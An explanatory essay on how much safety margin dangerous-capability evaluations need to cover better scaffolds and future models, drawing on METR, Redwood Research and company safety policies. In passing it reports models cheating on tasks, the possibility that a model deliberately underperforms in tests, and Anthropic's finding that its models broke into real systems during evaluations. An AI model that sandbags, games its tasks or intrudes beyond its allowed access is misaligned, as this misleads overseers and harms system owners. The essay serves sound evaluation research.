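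Knowing when to stop tuning is also hard. In an example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR (2024) asks whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. If a developer's own team can't find large gains in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will without a large effort. The team may have missed a simple trick, though, and progress elsewhere may later make the improvement easy. METR doesn't ask evaluators to rule out that one of a hundred untested ideas would bring large gains within a week. That is reasonable when the worry is a single rival team, but users of a public model will try far more than a hundred ideas.

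METR still separates tuning from scoring in its regular measurements. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run each task in a larger test set six times. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. Starace notes that for METR's original study of time horizons, two models got two to three engineer-weeks of scaffold tuning and the others got less. METR treated the published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

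### Better scaffolds and better models

The 12-point margin in the example covers better scaffolds for the tested model, but not the next model, which needs a separate allowance. Under METR's example protocol, evaluators consider separately what the model could plausibly do after a given number of months of elicitation and what it could do if the developer scaled it up. The right allowance depends on the decision being made.

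| Decision | Better scaffolds | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the model from the developer's own servers | until the next test | not needed |
| Publish the weights | for as long as people use them | not needed |
| Train a larger model before testing again | those available for the larger model | needed |

Some evaluators will want to divide the scaffold column further. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that AI companies include one buffer for weak elicitation on the day of the test and another for later advances in elicitation. It also suggests that thresholds should sometimes give months of warning before a model becomes dangerous.

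Adding the allowances together can count the same gain twice. Let r be the rise in the minimal-scaffold score from model N to model N+1, and let g′ be what the best scaffold adds to N+1. The next model's scaffolded score is then

B(N, H₀) + r + g′.

The evaluator can't measure g′ yet and may use the gain measured on model N instead. In the hacking example, the tuned scaffold and the repairs raised model N's score from 34 to 51, a gain of 17 points. If the evaluator extrapolates a 14-point rise from the trend, the estimate for the next model is 34 + 14 + 17 = 65. But suppose the developer trains the next model on successful runs from the scaffold, and 9 of the 14 points come from that training. The scaffold may then add only 8 points to the new model, for a total of 56. The estimate of 65 counted those 9 points twice, as scaffold gain and as progress between models.

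The error is small when scaffolds help both models about equally. On BrowseComp-Plus, for example, adding Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain from a memory to Opus 4.5's score with a simpler scaffold would have overestimated Opus 4.5's score with the memory by only 1.5 points.

An evaluator can use one margin to cover both the next model and better scaffolds for the current one if the trend line consists of scaffolded scores. If the evaluator has tested every past model in its best scaffold, extending the line forecasts how the next model will score in its best scaffold, without adding anything for ordinary progress in scaffolding. The same margin covers the current model as long as the next one will do at least as well in the scaffolds people are likely to use. It does not cover models with published weights, which people can keep improving long after the forecast ends.

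A safety margin has to cover plausible bad cases, so it must be larger than the expected improvement. The level reading suggests using N's scaffolded score as the limit for N+1 in a minimal scaffold, but many models would exceed that limit even if the forecast were right on average. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a later model scored about twice the earlier scaffolded result within four months.

METR's 2024 protocol avoided most of these calculations by setting one deliberately low threshold. If a model's measured horizon was under an hour, METR thought it unlikely that keeping the model, releasing it or scaling it up by as much as four times would bring more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Once models could do longer tasks, evaluators needed a more detailed argument.

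### The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report

In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR wanted to know whether this model, or anything OpenAI might develop in the following six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or could obtain and defend the computing resources to run without human help.

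METR tried two other scaffolds to see whether it had underestimated the current model. The estimated time horizon was below an hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, and a simple scaffold with compaction also seemed worse than METR's usual one. The task sets were not identical, so the comparison is rough. METR had allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. Counting runs in which the model had cheated as successes and removing seven faulty tasks had a larger effect, raising the estimate to about 5 hours 15 minutes, though METR thought it fair to count the cheating as failure.

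METR then projected the time horizon forward by resampling its data many times. For each sample, it calculated how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown and applied that rate to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It started the projection 60 days early because OpenAI might already have been using a similar model internally. For April 2026, 97.5% of the projections were below 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed that most other ways of extrapolating the trend would give less than 20 hours, and it considered even 20 hours too short for either danger.

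The 13-hour figure is about five times the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. After six months, that horizon would grow to just under 5 hours if horizons double every seven months, or to about 7.6 hours if they double every four. The rest of the allowance covers measurement error, faster growth and the 60-day head start. It can also cover some unexpected progress in scaffolding, but gains from the next model have to fit within the same allowance, and a new scaffold that lengthened the horizon fivefold would leave no room for them.

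METR therefore depended on OpenAI to say whether such a scaffold existed. OpenAI told METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. For its assessment, METR assumed without verification that this and OpenAI's other statements were true. Confidential information from OpenAI also supported the 20-hour limit. Even an honest assurance about elicitation techniques covers only those the company already knows about, so it can't rule out a scaffold that someone invents the following month.

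METR also had little time. It learned on 12 November that a bug might have affected the model it was testing, gathered its main results after that, and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. In its *autonomy evals guide*, METR hopes that an experienced small team can complete the recommended elicitation within a month. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report, although METR says it changed no conclusions in response to their review.

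METR can't check such a projection near the 20-hour limit with its current test suite. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### What has to hold for a score to limit the risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines several assumptions an evaluator makes when using an elicited score as an upper limit. The evaluator chooses a measure of harm, builds test tasks that resemble the harmful activity, elicits the model's best performance on them, and extrapolates to real use. If the tasks leave out an important part of the activity, better elicitation won't correct the estimate.

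In the elicitation step, a team of testers stands in for the people who might misuse the model, so the team must be at least as capable as those people. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, which would probably outnumber the lone terrorists likely to use the model and have more skill. No team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. A model might also deliberately underperform in a test, which evaluators can try to rule out by fine-tuning it on the dangerous task.

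Testers can also underestimate a model by pushing it to work as a person would. On the research tasks in RE-Bench, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. A scaffold that limited them to human habits might hide part of their ability.

Redwood Research mainly analyzes what it calls stationary deployments, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Because scaffolds keep improving, it recommends treating real use as a series of fixed periods and repeating the tests as methods advance. Testers can then adopt scaffolds that other people have published. This works only if the developer keeps the model on secure servers, where it can restrict access after a bad result. If the developer has published the weights, it can still repeat the tests but can't withdraw the model.

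Evaluators also have to test often enough. Outside developers took less than three months to raise Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified by 13 points. If a dangerous ability improved as quickly, an evaluator who retested every six months could be relying on an outdated limit for most of that time.

### What companies have committed to

The companies' safety policies leave much of this to judgement. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model without stronger safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds that would require them, a safety margin stated in words. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 replaces much of the old structure with Risk Reports, in which Anthropic presents its evidence and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy's main text prescribes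 no elicitation procedure or numerical margin. Anthropic writes there that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

Some of the thresholds still imply strong elicitation. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks what a "well-resourced team" could accomplish with the model, and gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. Such a team could afford to build a good scaffold, so a minimal-scaffold score would not show what the team could accomplish.

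Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models. This resembles the repeated testing that Redwood Research recommends, although Anthropic has not promised to repeat every evaluation. Anthropic will also publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal one poses significantly greater risks. Both conditions depend on a new model, so if someone found a much better scaffold for an existing one, the policy would allow Anthropic to wait for the next regular report.

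OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra take scaffolding into account more directly. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical for cybersecurity because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", so the rating describes the model in a suitable scaffold. The rules may soon change, since OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

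The breach also showed that thorough elicitation can make a test more dangerous, because evaluators may have to remove a model's safeguards and give it powerful tools to see everything it can do. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic found evidence that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations. OpenAI kept many research workloads related to Astra and cybersecurity paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. A developer may therefore need secure facilities before it can safely learn how large its safety margin should be.

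### Reporting both scores

A score from the best scaffold can mislead people who want to know what a model will do in ordinary use. METR notes that earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. A company deciding whether to buy an AI product would learn little from a score that took experts a month of tuning to reach.

Evaluators can answer this objection by publishing both scores, as the ARC Prize Foundation did for GPT-6 Astra. The minimal-scaffold score suggests what a user gets with little effort, while the scaffolded score is more relevant to misuse by a determined group. Readers also need to know the cost. In its protocol, METR sets each task's computing budget at no less than twice the cost of the human labour it would replace, but notes that more expensive successes could still be worrying.

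Academic papers often omit the details needed for such comparisons. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They compared the tested models with the best ones available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. In an earlier version of the audit, which Starace cites, the median gap was 10.85 points across 4,766 papers.

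The size of that gap depends on when the tests took place, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may choose models more carefully, so the gap may be larger in the other papers. Both figures compare models and don't measure weak scaffolding, so a paper that tested the best model with a single prompt would have a gap of zero.

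Gringras and Salahshoor also give an illustration in which an older model, weaker reasoning settings, a poorer scaffold and other shortcomings together leave about 12% of the best system's capability. They warn that some of the factors overlap. For example, the scaffolding factor also includes a change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so using it as an allowance for scaffolds alone would bring back the double counting described above.

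Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Among full papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. They report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, instead treats any one benchmark result as a snapshot and looks for trends across models and elicitation methods. Following a trend requires dates, and only 18.4% of the full papers in the audit said when the evaluation took place. Without that date, nobody can work out how much warning a scaffolded score gave of the next model's capability.
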